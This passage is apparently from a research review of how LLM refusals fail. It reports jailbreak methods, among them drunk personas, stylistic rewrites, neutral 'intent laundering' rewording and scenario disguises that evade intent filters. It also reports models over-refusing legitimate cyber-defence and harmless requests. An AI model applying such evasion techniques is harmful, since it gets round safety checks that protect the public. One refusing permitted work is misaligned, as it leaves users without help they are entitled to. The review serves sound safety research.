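Galisai and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of "stylistic robustness", but their rewrites change the task as well as the style. They did this deliberately to exploit competing objectives as well as mismatched generalisation. The 55% is therefore the combined effect of an unfamiliar style and a new task. Separating the two effects would require testing the new task in ordinary prose, or the original task in the same literary style, and the benchmark includes neither.

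Three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, judged the answers by majority vote, and people reviewed the uncertain cases. All three companies also had models in the test. Even if half of the answers judged harmful were actually harmless, the ASR would be about 28%, still seven times the rate for plain requests. The benchmark is strong evidence that a low ASR on plain requests can hide a serious weakness, but it can't show how much of that weakness is due to style.

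### Models that write as if drunk

The model's own writing style can also matter. In *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026) made five models write as if they were drunk and then gave them the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. In the University of New South Wales's September announcement of the work, *Researchers get AI ‘drunk’ to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots*, Mackey-Laws (2026) reported that training on drunken text makes models more likely to leak secrets and answer harmful questions.

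Shetty and colleagues used three methods to make models write like a drunk person: instructing the model to do so, fine-tuning it on about 57,000 messages from a Reddit forum about drinking and a website of late-night texts, and using reinforcement learning to reward writing that a classifier rated as drunk. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model itself, so a chatbot user can't do either by typing a message. The table shows the ASR for each method. OpenAI's safety checks blocked the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5.

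| Model | Instructed | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | | |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 41% | |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 51% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 63% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 74% | 53% |

These tables don't include the unmodified models, so it is hard to say how much the drunkenness raised the ASR. For Llama 3.1 8B, a rough baseline comes from Cisneros-Velarde, who gave the model the same 100 requests in plain form and found an ASR of 5%, using the same judge model with stricter instructions. A rise from about 5% to between 35% and 76% would be large even after allowing for the looser judging in these tables. The 90% for Mistral is harder to interpret, because an earlier Mistral model answered even very unsafe requests when it had no protective instructions.

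Shetty and colleagues instructed their judge to count an answer as a success if it showed willingness to help and gave some seemingly related information, even if the information was unusable. They also counted incoherent answers, reasoning that an attacker could ask for a clearer version. The judge agreed substantially with human labels, with a kappa of 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

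### Was it the drunkenness?

Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training text is harmless, so they fine-tuned the three open models on everyday dialogue with typing errors added.

| Model | Everyday dialogue with typos | Drunk messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 74% |

Shetty and colleagues call the difference significant and conclude that "surface-level style perturbations alone do not drive harmful behaviours". Their figures only weakly support this. Sober text with typos produced most of the effect on both Llama models and a larger effect on Mistral. With only 100 requests, none of the three differences is statistically significant at the usual threshold if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. A third set of models, fine-tuned on everyday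 dialogue without typos, would have shown how much of the damage came from fine-tuning alone.

The controls for the instructed version are also mixed. On GPT-3.5, the drunk persona reached 45%, compared with 35% for a sober but uninhibited persona and 26% for one that only made spelling and grammar mistakes. On Llama 2, the persona that made mistakes scored highest, at 44%, followed by the drunk persona at 31% and the uninhibited one at 17%. Shetty and colleagues showed fairly convincingly that toxic training messages don't explain why the fine-tuned models were less safe. Removing the roughly 11,000 toxic messages did not make the models consistently safer, as the ASR rose on Llama 2 and Mistral and fell by only three points on Llama 3.1.

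### Secrets

Shetty and colleagues tested privacy with ConfAIde, a set of questions about when it is acceptable to share personal information. In its hardest part, a character learns a secret in confidence and the model must decide whether to pass it on. *“Drunk” AI is terrible at keeping secrets* (Markovic, 2026) reports that GPT-4 judged sharing the secret acceptable in 6% of the scenarios by default, 54% when instructed to act drunk and 75% after fine-tuning.

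The other measures are less consistent. GPT-4's written replies disclosed the secret 100% of the time before any change, and 97% and 96% of the time afterwards. Mistral's rate fell from 69% to 57% after fine-tuning. GPT-4 also became much worse at working out which characters knew the secret. Its error rate rose from 12% to 90% when instructed and 99% when fine-tuned. These errors may explain part of its apparent indiscretion, because a model that can't keep track of who knows a secret will give bad advice about it even if its attitude to privacy hasn't changed.

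### Comparing the designs

The experiments in this area all concern style in some sense, but each changed something else as well.

| Study | Style changed | What else differed | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda and Rai | Tone of the request | Eleven attempts against one, and often the request's wording | Yes |
| Miao and colleagues | Distress before the request | A little extra text | Yes, along with harmless ones |
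| Haq and Saldías | Dialect of the instruction | Stated identity, in the main comparison | No |
| Xu | Language variety of the request | Possible changes in translation | Yes |
| Galisai and colleagues | Literary style of the request | The task | Yes |
| Shetty and colleagues | The model's own writing | A persona or further training | Yes |

The studies that changed little besides style (Miao et al. and Xu) found small effects or none on harmful requests. The largest effects came from studies that also changed the task or the model. The comparison is rough because the models and judges differed between studies, but it suggests that an emotional tone or a dialect does little by itself to weaken refusals.

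Joking doesn't fit that pattern, since Gemma 3 27B's high ASR on joking requests almost disappeared when Cisneros-Velarde removed only the joking elements. Either humour has an unusually strong effect or Gemma is unusually sensitive to style. The eleven-tone study doesn't show which, because it included no Gemma model. Haq and Saldías did test a Gemma model, but only on harmless prompts.

Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B appear in both the joking test and the eleven-tone study. The 8B model was far more vulnerable to joking, but the 70B model did worse with emotional tones, whether or not the request kept its wording. If every style exploited the same weakness, the same model should have done worse both times. The two studies used different judges and ways of counting, so this is only a hint that resistance to one style doesn't carry over to another. A much better test would give both models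 the same requests as jokes and in a fearful tone, with one attempt at each and a single judge.

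## Trigger words in safety tests and in refusals

Joking frames and changes of tone can leave a request's wording unchanged, but in *Intent Laundering*, Shahriar Golchin and Marc Wetter changed the wording itself. They argue that the standard test sets are full of trigger cues, and that models refuse the requests in them largely because of those cues. If they are right, a low attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench or HarmBench is weak evidence of safety. Reliance on such cues would also help explain over-refusal.

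### Recurring phrases and near-duplicates

Golchin and Wetter combined AdvBench with 200 HarmBench requests and drew word clouds of the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. Trigger cues dominated all three clouds. Some cues are negative in any context, while others are ordinary words that become incriminating in combination. Golchin and Wetter argue that people with harmful purposes rarely use such cues because the cues would give them away. This is plausible, but they did not compare the test sets with real harmful requests, and some people who misuse chatbots may well be blunt.

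To find near-duplicates, they used a small language model to turn each request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared the vectors *u* and *v* of every pair of requests by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The similarity score is 1 when both vectors point in the same direction. A request counted as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request reached a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-identical to another one, and at 0.99 over 11% were. At 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench was duplicated, compared with just over 6% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of its own maths sample.

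Maths problems are longer than AdvBench's one-line requests and contain more names and numbers, so they would probably look more varied on this measure anyway. But the repetition in AdvBench is hard to dismiss, because only 207 of its 520 requests remained when Golchin and Wetter kept one from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9. A model's success or failure at refusing a common purpose is therefore counted many times. Cisneros-Velarde used all 520 requests in his test of joking, so Gemma's 294 unsafe answers probably cover far fewer distinct purposes.

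### Neutral wording, same purpose

Golchin and Wetter then had GPT-5.1 rewrite the remaining AdvBench requests and the 200 from HarmBench in neutral wording without changing their purpose. They gave the original and rewritten requests to ten models. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, neutral | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, neutral |
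|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.93 | 82.61 | 11.00 | 78.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.42 | 79.71 | 8.50 | 70.50 |
| Grok 4 | 17.87 | 90.82 | 36.00 | 80.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 81.18 | 0.50 | 89.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.14 | 91.79 | 14.00 | 80.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 89.37 | 5.00 | 79.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.35 | 92.27 | 21.50 | 81.00 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.48 | 86.96 | 4.00 | 70.50 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.48 | 85.02 | 4.50 | 78.50 |
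| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.00 | 95.65 | 0.50 | 83.00 |
| *Mean* | *3.86* | *87.54* | *10.55* | *79.10* |

On StrongREJECT, a third test set that was not used to design the method, the mean success rate rose from 3.54% to 88.06%. With repeated revision, the success rate reached 90% or more on every model, so the method is an effective attack as well as an audit.

A model's score on the original requests did not reliably predict its score on the neutral ones. GPT-4o gave an unsafe answer to only one of the original HarmBench requests, but had the highest ASR of all ten models on the neutral versions. Grok 4 had by far the highest ASR on the originals, but was close to the average on the neutral versions.

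### Did the words make the difference?

Golchin and Wetter conclude that trigger cues explain the refusals more than harmful purpose does. The rise is far too large to be chance, but the rewriting changed the setting of the requests as well as their words. No version changed only the words, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

It is also hard to remove a cue without removing evidence of the purpose, as the question about how much salt a fern can take shows. A model that answers such a question may have been relying on the alarming word that was removed, or it may have had no way to tell what the asker wanted. The judge model had an advantage because it was told the original purpose and the tested models were not.

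GPT-5.1, which had done the rewriting, also judged the answers. Golchin and Wetter compared its labels with the majority view of three human experts on 100 answers. It agreed with them 90% of the time on whether an answer was unsafe and 94% on whether it was practical. The experts agreed with one another less often, at 82% and 77%. The judge's figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the answers were probably unsafe, and a judge that called every answer unsafe would also have agreed with the experts most of the time. But judge error can't explain the result. If the sample was representative and all ten disagreements about safety were false alarms, the mean attack success rate on AdvBench would still be above 75%.

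Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells training data and says that over 90% of leading US AI labs are its customers. Labelbox's *red teaming* page also advertises datasets and expert services for safety testing, so the company stands to gain if developers decide that the free public test sets are inadequate. This makes independent replication more valuable, though it is no reason to reject the numbers.

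Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, came much closer to isolating the effect of words. They tested eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters, replacing one word in each request with a synonym that had no association with harm. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points on harmless requests that models often refused, and by 8 to 23 points on harmful requests. Replacing an unimportant word in the harmless requests changed refusals by at most 2 points.

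The answers to those harmful requests became hardly more dangerous, however. A guard model's harmfulness score for them rose by at most 0.04, so even when a model stopped refusing, its answer was often harmless. For a quarter of the harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues found no substitute word that kept the meaning without the association with harm. Removing every cue would presumably do more than replacing one word, and most of the models in Golchin and Wetter's test were larger. Even so, these results make it doubtful that vocabulary alone produced a rise of 70 or 80 points.

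The change of setting probably contributed. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for 120 harmful purposes, each in four versions, with or without an explicit mention of the risk and with or without added detail about the circumstances. The requests were abstract and did not ask for usable instructions. Each of 25 models or model versions first had to state the purpose of a request, and the main comparison included only pairs of requests for which the model had identified the purpose both times.

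Added detail lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 30.8). It also raised harmful cooperation by 10.7 points, although this result is less certain. Mentioning the risk explicitly did not raise refusals; the estimate was a fall of 9.8 points, with an interval from a fall of 23 to a rise of 4.7. So models can recognise what a request is for and still become more willing to help when it comes with a concrete setting. Gemma models shifted the most, which fits the possibility raised by the joking test that Gemma is unusually sensitive to how someone presents a request.

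The labels in this experiment were only moderately reliable. On 400 answers chosen to include many borderline cases, they matched human judgement 77.3% of the time for refusals and 76.5% for harmful cooperation. When Wang and colleagues counted only cases where the model had recovered every part of the request's meaning, the fall in refusals shrank to 6.4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

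A better test set would change only the purpose of a request. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) does this with harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of each task, which are meant to match in detail and complexity. Language models both wrote the requests and checked their purpose, so the match depends on those models' judgement.

### Refusing people who defend computer systems

Security work is a natural place to look for over-refusal because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

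The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Claude refused 19.5% of all requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. These rates include vague or watered-down help as well as outright refusals. The models refused most often on some of the most important tasks:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Securing a system against attack | 43.8% |
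| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The requests with and without security vocabulary were whatever the students happened to ask, not matched pairs, although Campbell and colleagues describe them as semantically equivalent. A student analysing malware is more likely to use security vocabulary than one reading logs, and is also asking for something closer to what an attacker might want. Some of the difference between 30.5% and 11.2% must therefore come from the tasks.

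The vocabulary also explains few of the refusals. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, which is possible only if about one conversation in twenty contained the listed words. If *s* is that share, then

$$30.5s+11.2(1-s)=12.2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s\approx 0.05$$

Roughly 120 conversations had requests with the listed words, and they accounted for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The other 250 or so came from requests without those words.

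Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training classifiers to predict refusals. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier that used only the presence of security vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used vectors representing the whole request scored 0.827. They infer that the models respond to a general resemblance to harmful requests rather than to a list of forbidden words. They are probably right, but the comparison is a little unfair. A feature present in so few conversations can't predict most refusals, however strong its effect is.

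The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or similar authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. Among requests with security vocabulary, the rates were 50.0% and 28.7%, but the 50.0% seems to be based on only about ten conversations. Campbell and colleagues also rephrased refused requests to remove the claim of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. If they retried only the refused requests, though, the rate could not have risen, and some would probably have succeeded on a second attempt even without rephrasing.

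A model has some reason to distrust such claims, because an attacker can make them just as easily. Developers have tried to solve this by checking identity outside the conversation. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from July, describes Anthropic and OpenAI programmes that give verified security professionals access to models with fewer automatic refusals. Some verified users complained that the same request could get a full answer one day and a refusal another. A month later, Bianco (2026) wrote in *The safety penalty*, on the blog of the security group Cisco Talos, that increasingly restrictive models were hampering teams during live incidents. The problem evidently outlasted the 2024 models. These accounts can't show whether it has grown or shrunk, but repeating the competition test on current models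 would.

### How refusal becomes tied to harmless words

Because training pairs don't specify what made a request harmful, a model can also learn to associate refusal with harmless phrases. Suppose a training set pairs a refusal with "Can you help me write a watering schedule that will kill my colleague's fern?" Training on this pair makes a refusal more likely after the whole sentence, including its harmless parts, such as asking for help and writing a watering schedule. Unless other examples correct the association, the model may become more likely to refuse other requests for watering schedules.

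Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this explanation. They used a training objective that balances harmful and harmless examples:

$$L=\alpha\sum_i \ell(h_i,r_i)+(1-\alpha)\sum_j \ell(b_j,a_j)$$

Here *h* is a harmful request and *r* a refusal, *b* is a harmless request and *a* a helpful answer, and *ℓ* measures how far the model is from producing the desired response. The weight *α* sets how much the refusals count. GPT-4o removed the harmful part of each harmful training request, then paraphrased the harmless remainder at three levels, each further from the original.

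Before training, a version of Llama 3 8B without safety restrictions refused 3.63% of the harmless remainders. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them and 96% of the loosest paraphrases, so it had probably learned to refuse almost anything. The results with *α* at 0.2 are more informative. That model refused 71% of the remainders, 64% of the middle level of paraphrases and 45% of the loosest. The more closely a harmless request resembled a harmful one from training, the more often the model refused it.

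Kim and Kim showed that individual words can acquire this effect from a small number of examples. For each of five words, they trained a model on the same 256 harmful requests and the same explanations for refusing, but added a stock apology only to the answers whose requests contained that word, about 51 per word. They then tested each model on 50 harmless questions per word. The table shows the percentage of harmless questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered. The middle column averages the four models that had learned to apologise for a different word.

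| Word in the question | No apologies in training | Apology tied to another word | Apology tied to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80 | 83 | 70 |
| Kill | 82 | 82.5 | 76 |
| Money | 60 | 42 | 36 |
| Steal | 64 | 65.5 | 52 |
| Shoot | 88 | 88.5 | 72 |

For "drug", "steal" and "shoot", compliance fell noticeably only when the apology was tied to that word. The result for "money" is less clear, because most of the drop occurred regardless of which word the apology was tied to. With 50 questions per word, a single question changes the compliance rate by two percentage points, so the small differences for "money" and "kill" could be chance. However, compliance moved in the predicted direction for all five words, and the only change was where a stock sentence was placed.

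Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect of such words inside the models. They added either an alarming word or a neutral one of similar length to 96 prompts and recorded the model's internal activations just before it began to answer. For prompt *p* and word pair *w*, the difference is

$$D_{pw}=h^{\text{alarming}}_{pw}-h^{\text{neutral}}_{pw}$$

where *h* is the vector of activations. In the model they studied most closely, the differences for 21 of the 24 word pairs pointed in nearly the same direction. In all eight models, artificially adding the average difference to the activations raised refusals of unchanged prompts, by 4 to 39 points. Subtracting it undid between 41% and 92% of the refusals that an inserted alarming word had caused. So different alarming words act at least partly through a common internal signal. The model studied most closely could usually pick out the inserted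 word as one that didn't belong when asked about it separately, but refused more often all the same.

Words that name a tone or style of writing tended to shift the signal away from refusal and lower refusals, including refusals of harmful requests. A joking frame might therefore succeed even when the alarming words remain, because its style may reduce refusals more than those words increase them. This is still a guess, since Zhang and colleagues tested single words and not joking frames, but the same measurements on Gemma 3 27B could check it.

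### Retraining with better examples

If training ties refusals to harmless cues, then harmless examples containing those cues should loosen the tie. Xue and colleagues used 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful training data and compared them with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general training set. These are the results for the Llama 3 model:

| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 matched examples |
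|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests refused* | | | |
| Everyday dialogue (Koala) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard harmless lookalikes (OR-Bench) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| *Harmful requests answered* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% |
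| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

The matched examples did far better on harmless requests but reduced safety modestly. They seem to have worked because they were similar to the harmful data, since replacing them with looser paraphrases raised refusals of everyday dialogue from 21% to between 55% and 60%. In this table, refusals ended up above the original level on all five harmless tests, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below that level.

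The comparison also makes the method look better than it is, because the baseline was unusually weak. That model refused 96% of school maths problems, and no commercial developer would release it. The gain was smaller with a reinforcement learning method that refused fewer ordinary requests to begin with. There, the matched examples cut refusals on the harmless half of JailbreakBench from 67% to 18%, but the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the model answered rose from 8% to 25%. Xue and colleagues also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, an approach that did poorly in the JailbreakBench comparison of judges.

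Kim and Kim's remedy changes the refusals in the training data, not the requests. Training Llama 3.1 8B on reasons without the stock apology raised its compliance with the harmless questions in XSTest from 39% to 71%. Kim and Kim found that much of the loss in compliance came from giving every refusal the same opening, whatever it said. Compliance was only 44% when a friendly thank-you replaced the apology before the reasons, and 55% with fifteen differently worded apologies. Developers who want to keep an apology could therefore get part of the benefit by varying its wording.

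Neither remedy makes models clearly better at recognizing harmful requests that are worded harmlessly. On four test sets that include such requests, Kim and Kim's Llama model complied with an average of 20% of requests when trained on reasons alone and 21% when trained with the apology. For Mistral 7B the figures were 15% and 16%. The models did become much less likely to refuse an innocent question because of an alarming word.

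## Asking a model to judge the motive behind a request

A more direct way to catch harmful requests in harmless wording is to ask a model what the person probably wants before any model answers the request. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, using an intent classifier made by giving an ordinary chatbot model written instructions.

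In this set-up, a second copy of the model reads each request first. It is told that the request may come from an ordinary user or from someone trying to get around the safeguards. It then scores the request from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless) and gives its reasons. A score of 2 means the evidence is mixed. The filter blocks requests that score 0 or 1 and passes the rest, so uncertain cases get through.

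Xu and colleagues ran the filter on eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They used the 100 harmful requests in a public set called MaliciousInstruct, each disguised in eight ways that other researchers had already published. The *pass rate* is the share of requests that get through:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\big(s(x)\ge 2\big)$$

Here *D* is the set of requests, *s* is the filter's score, and the indicator **1** equals 1 when the score is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. Unlike an attack success rate, the pass rate doesn't depend on a judge model, because it uses only the filter's scores.

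### Odd requests and ordinary-looking ones

In plain wording, 1.5% of the harmful requests passed. Five of the eight disguises made a request look conspicuously odd, for example by putting it in code or openly telling the model to drop its rules. Their pass rates, averaged over the eleven models, ran from 0.2% to 15.6%. The other three disguises made a request resemble something an ordinary user might ask, and their pass rates ran from 49.6% to 75.1%. Averaging the published figures within each group gives this comparison:

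| Disguise | Passed the filter | Unsafe answers, no filter | Unsafe answers, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuously odd (five) | 4.6% | 44.2% | 3.0% |
| Resembling ordinary requests (three) | 59.1% | 42.2% | 29.0% |

Without the filter, odd disguises and ordinary-looking ones worked about equally often. With it, the odd ones almost stopped working, while the ordinary-looking ones worked about two thirds as often as before. GPT-4 judged which answers were unsafe, using a loose standard that counted any information someone could plausibly misuse, but the gap in pass rates is just as wide.

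The filter and the chatbot were copies of the same model, yet their results often conflicted. With requests disguised in one unusual way, DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers to 87 out of 100 as a chatbot but blocked all 100 as a filter. So it could classify the requests as harmful, but still answered most of them. Competing objectives would explain this, since a filter only has to give a score, not complete the task.

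GPT-4o was inconsistent in the other direction. As a filter, it passed 99 of 100 requests in one of the ordinary-looking disguises, but as a chatbot it gave no unsafe answer to any of them. It apparently judged the asker's motive to be good but still would not provide what they asked for. Replacing GPT-4o's refusals with its judgement of motive would have made a product less safe in this case.

### Newer models and historical questions

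Two of the three ordinary-looking disguises kept the harmful request as it was and added a scenario that gave a reason for asking. The third reworded the request as a question about the past. Three OpenAI models (GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini) handled the scenarios much better than the other eight models, but were only slightly better with the questions about the past.

| Average pass rate | GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini | Other eight models |
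|---|---|---|
| First scenario | 6% | 70% |
| Second scenario | 2% | 68% |
| Historical question | 69% | 77% |

Individually, o4-mini let through 49 of the 100 historical questions, GPT-5 let through 73 and o3 let through 86. One possible reason for the difference is that the three models had learned to discount a stated reason when the harmful request was still visible, whereas a historical question contains no such request. Often it is also a legitimate question that a history student could send word for word. Xu and colleagues know that each question had a harmful purpose only because they started from a list of harmful requests, so some of the responses counted as misses may have been sensible readings of the text.

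The reasons the filters gave for their scores support the same conclusion. GPT-5 gave one historical question the top score, citing apparent academic interest and no signs of a jailbreak. Low scores for the odd requests came with remarks about attempts to bypass the safeguards. However, a model's explanation of a score may not describe what produced it.

Xu and colleagues also had the models rate how closely each request resembled a normal one. Disguises with higher ratings generally had higher pass rates. This evidence is weaker than it seems because there are only eight disguises, the same models supplied both sets of scores, and asking whether a request looks normal is close to asking whether its motive looks harmless. The researchers didn't compare the ratings with human ones, and they describe the result as an association.

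### Where a joking request would fall

None of the eight disguises was a joke. The filter might well have treated the joking frames that Cisneros-Velarde tested like the odd requests. They contained the original request word for word, and this filter blocked 98.5% of harmful requests in plain wording. The frame was also fixed and rather peculiar, which would give the filter another cue. Unlike a chatbot, the filter doesn't have to continue a conversation, so it should be less likely to go along with a joke.

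But the scenarios also left the original request intact, and on average about half of those requests passed. Adding a reason was enough to make most of the models frequently accept requests they had almost always blocked. A joking tone could have the same effect, because it is also evidence about motive. People often joke with chatbots, and someone who asks for something terrible as a joke is probably less likely to want it than someone who asks seriously. A filter that scores motive might therefore be right about the average joker and still pass a request whose answer would be dangerous whoever received it.

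Of these two outcomes, the second seems more likely for the eight models that readily accepted scenarios. GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini would probably do better with a joke wrapped around an unchanged request, and worse with a joke that also reworded the request. Testing these guesses would take little work, since the filter needs only one score per request. The test should also include harmless jokes, such as the dead fern, because a filter that blocks those too is reacting to humor and isn't useful.

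### Harmless requests that the filter blocked

To choose the cut-off, Xu and colleagues ran the filter on the harmless questions in XSTest and on the 100 harmful requests in plain wording. These are the average pass rates for the eleven models:

| Lowest score that passes | Harmless questions passed | Plain harmful requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2% | 5.6% |
| 2 (chosen) | 93.1% | 1.5% |
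| 3 | 86.6% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 63.2% | 0.6% |

At the chosen cut-off, the filter blocked about 7% of the harmless questions. Most of these scored 0 (5.8% of all the harmless questions), so a more lenient cut-off would have let few of them through. A stricter cut-off that required a score of 4 would have blocked more than a third of the harmless questions and still passed any disguised request that the filter rated definitely harmless, as GPT-5 rated the historical question.

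Xu and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same 100 harmful requests as in their main test, which can make results look better than they should. The effect is probably small here, because cut-offs of 2 and 3 give almost the same results for harmful requests, and they chose the cut-off using the plainly worded versions, not the disguised ones.

The 7% applies only to XSTest, which is deliberately full of alarming words, so everyday requests would probably be blocked less often. But the questions have been public since 2023, and some models may have trained on them, which could make the figure too low. Xu and colleagues did not test the filter on ordinary user traffic, where harmful requests are rare enough that even a small false-positive rate could mean that most blocked requests are harmless. They also wrote a second filter with a description of one kind of attack. It blocked many requests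 that the first had passed, but they didn't measure how many harmless requests it blocked. A filter warned specifically about jokes would need that measurement too.

### What users want a model to answer

Calculating a false-positive rate requires knowing which requests a model should answer. Xu and colleagues asked 95 people about seven requests that could come from an innocent or a malicious user. In four requests, the user gave a protective reason for asking. In the other three, the user asked how someone had carried out an incident the user had heard about. Xu and colleagues reminded participants that refusing could turn away ordinary users and that answering could help malicious ones.

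| Request | Refuse | Not sure | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tactics of emotional manipulation, to recognise them | 12.6% | 37.9% | 49.5% |
| Common scams, to check whether parents had fallen for one | 13.7% | 32.6% | 53.7% |
| How scammers obtain personal data, to prevent it | 14.7% | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| How a burglar in the news committed the crime | 23.1% | 29.5% | 47.4% |
| How hackers broke into a website in the news | 34.7% | 42.1% | 23.2% |
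| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory | 66.3% | 21.1% | 12.6% |
| Names of pornographic sites, to block them for a child | 72.6% | 17.9% | 9.5% |

Only two requests had a majority for responding, and only two had a majority for refusing. With 95 people, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about ten points even if the sample was representative. Xu and colleagues don't describe how they recruited participants. The differences among the first three requests mean little, but the gap between those three and the last two is far too large to be chance.

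Slightly more people would refuse a parent's request for a list of pornographic sites to block than a request for an account of a homemade bomb, so they evidently didn't rank the requests by how dangerous an answer would be. Perhaps they reacted to the subject, or thought that a parent could simply install filtering software. The stated motive alone can't explain the answers either, because the requests about emotional manipulation and pornographic sites both stated a protective one, yet 12.6% favoured refusing the first and 72.6% the second.

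The three options also left out what a careful person might do, which is to describe the bomb incident in outline without the chemistry. Xu and colleagues note that the answers show whether people want a response, but not what it should contain. In a separate question, 66.3% said a model had refused at least one request of theirs that they considered legitimate. That share is large enough to worry a developer, but it doesn't measure how often refusals happen.

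### Identical words with different purposes

A filter that uses only the text of a request can't distinguish between two people who send the same words for different reasons. If a gardener and a saboteur both ask how much salt a potted fern can take, the filter has to block both or allow both. Making the filter larger or training it on more data wouldn't change this, because the difference in motive isn't in the text.

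The same reasoning applies to whole populations of users. Let *H*(*x*) be the probability that someone with a harmful purpose sends text *x*, and *B*(*x*) the probability that someone with a harmless purpose sends it. For any filter that sees only the text,

$$\Pr(\text{block}\mid\text{harmful})-\Pr(\text{block}\mid\text{harmless})\;\le\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \lvert H(x)-B(x)\rvert$$

The right-hand side is 1 if the two groups never send the same text and 0 if they send the same texts equally often. In the second case, a filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests must also block 90% of harmless ones. Real users fall somewhere in between. Laundered requests make the harmful group's wording more like everyone else's, which lowers the best result any text-only filter can reach.

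Context can raise that limit. If the filter also sees some context *c*, such as earlier messages, the formula applies to the pair (*x*, *c*), and the right-hand side either grows or stays the same. Suppose the person asking about salt complained last week that a colleague's fern had beaten his in the office plant show. If the filter sees that complaint, his case looks different from the gardener's even though their questions are worded identically.

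Extra information can make a real filter's decisions worse, though not an ideal one's. In the cyber defence competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models refused more often when students said they were authorised. Wang and colleagues found that adding details about the circumstances of a request made models more willing to help with a purpose they had already recognised as harmful. Information from outside the message, such as a verified employer or a long record of ordinary use, is harder to fake than claims within it.

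Xu and colleagues suggest that account history might help, but they didn't test it, and it has its own problems. A new account has no history, and a person whose old account looks suspicious can open another. Keeping and inspecting old conversations also reduces users' privacy somewhat. A defender can have a record of refused requests as easily as an attacker can. The students in the competition, for example, would have looked very suspicious after a weekend of analysing malware.

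A model sometimes doesn't need to know the motive behind a request, because it can give an answer that is safe for everyone. If a user asks about salt in a fern's soil, the model can explain how to flush it out, which helps a gardener a lot and a saboteur very little. This works less well when innocent and malicious users need the same facts.

### Covert tests by a US government auditor

In April 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They tried to get help planning violent attacks or attacks on infrastructure. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than twelve hours. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and expert interviews,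 and judged it viable. GAO says the information wasn't new, but the chatbots could assemble it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

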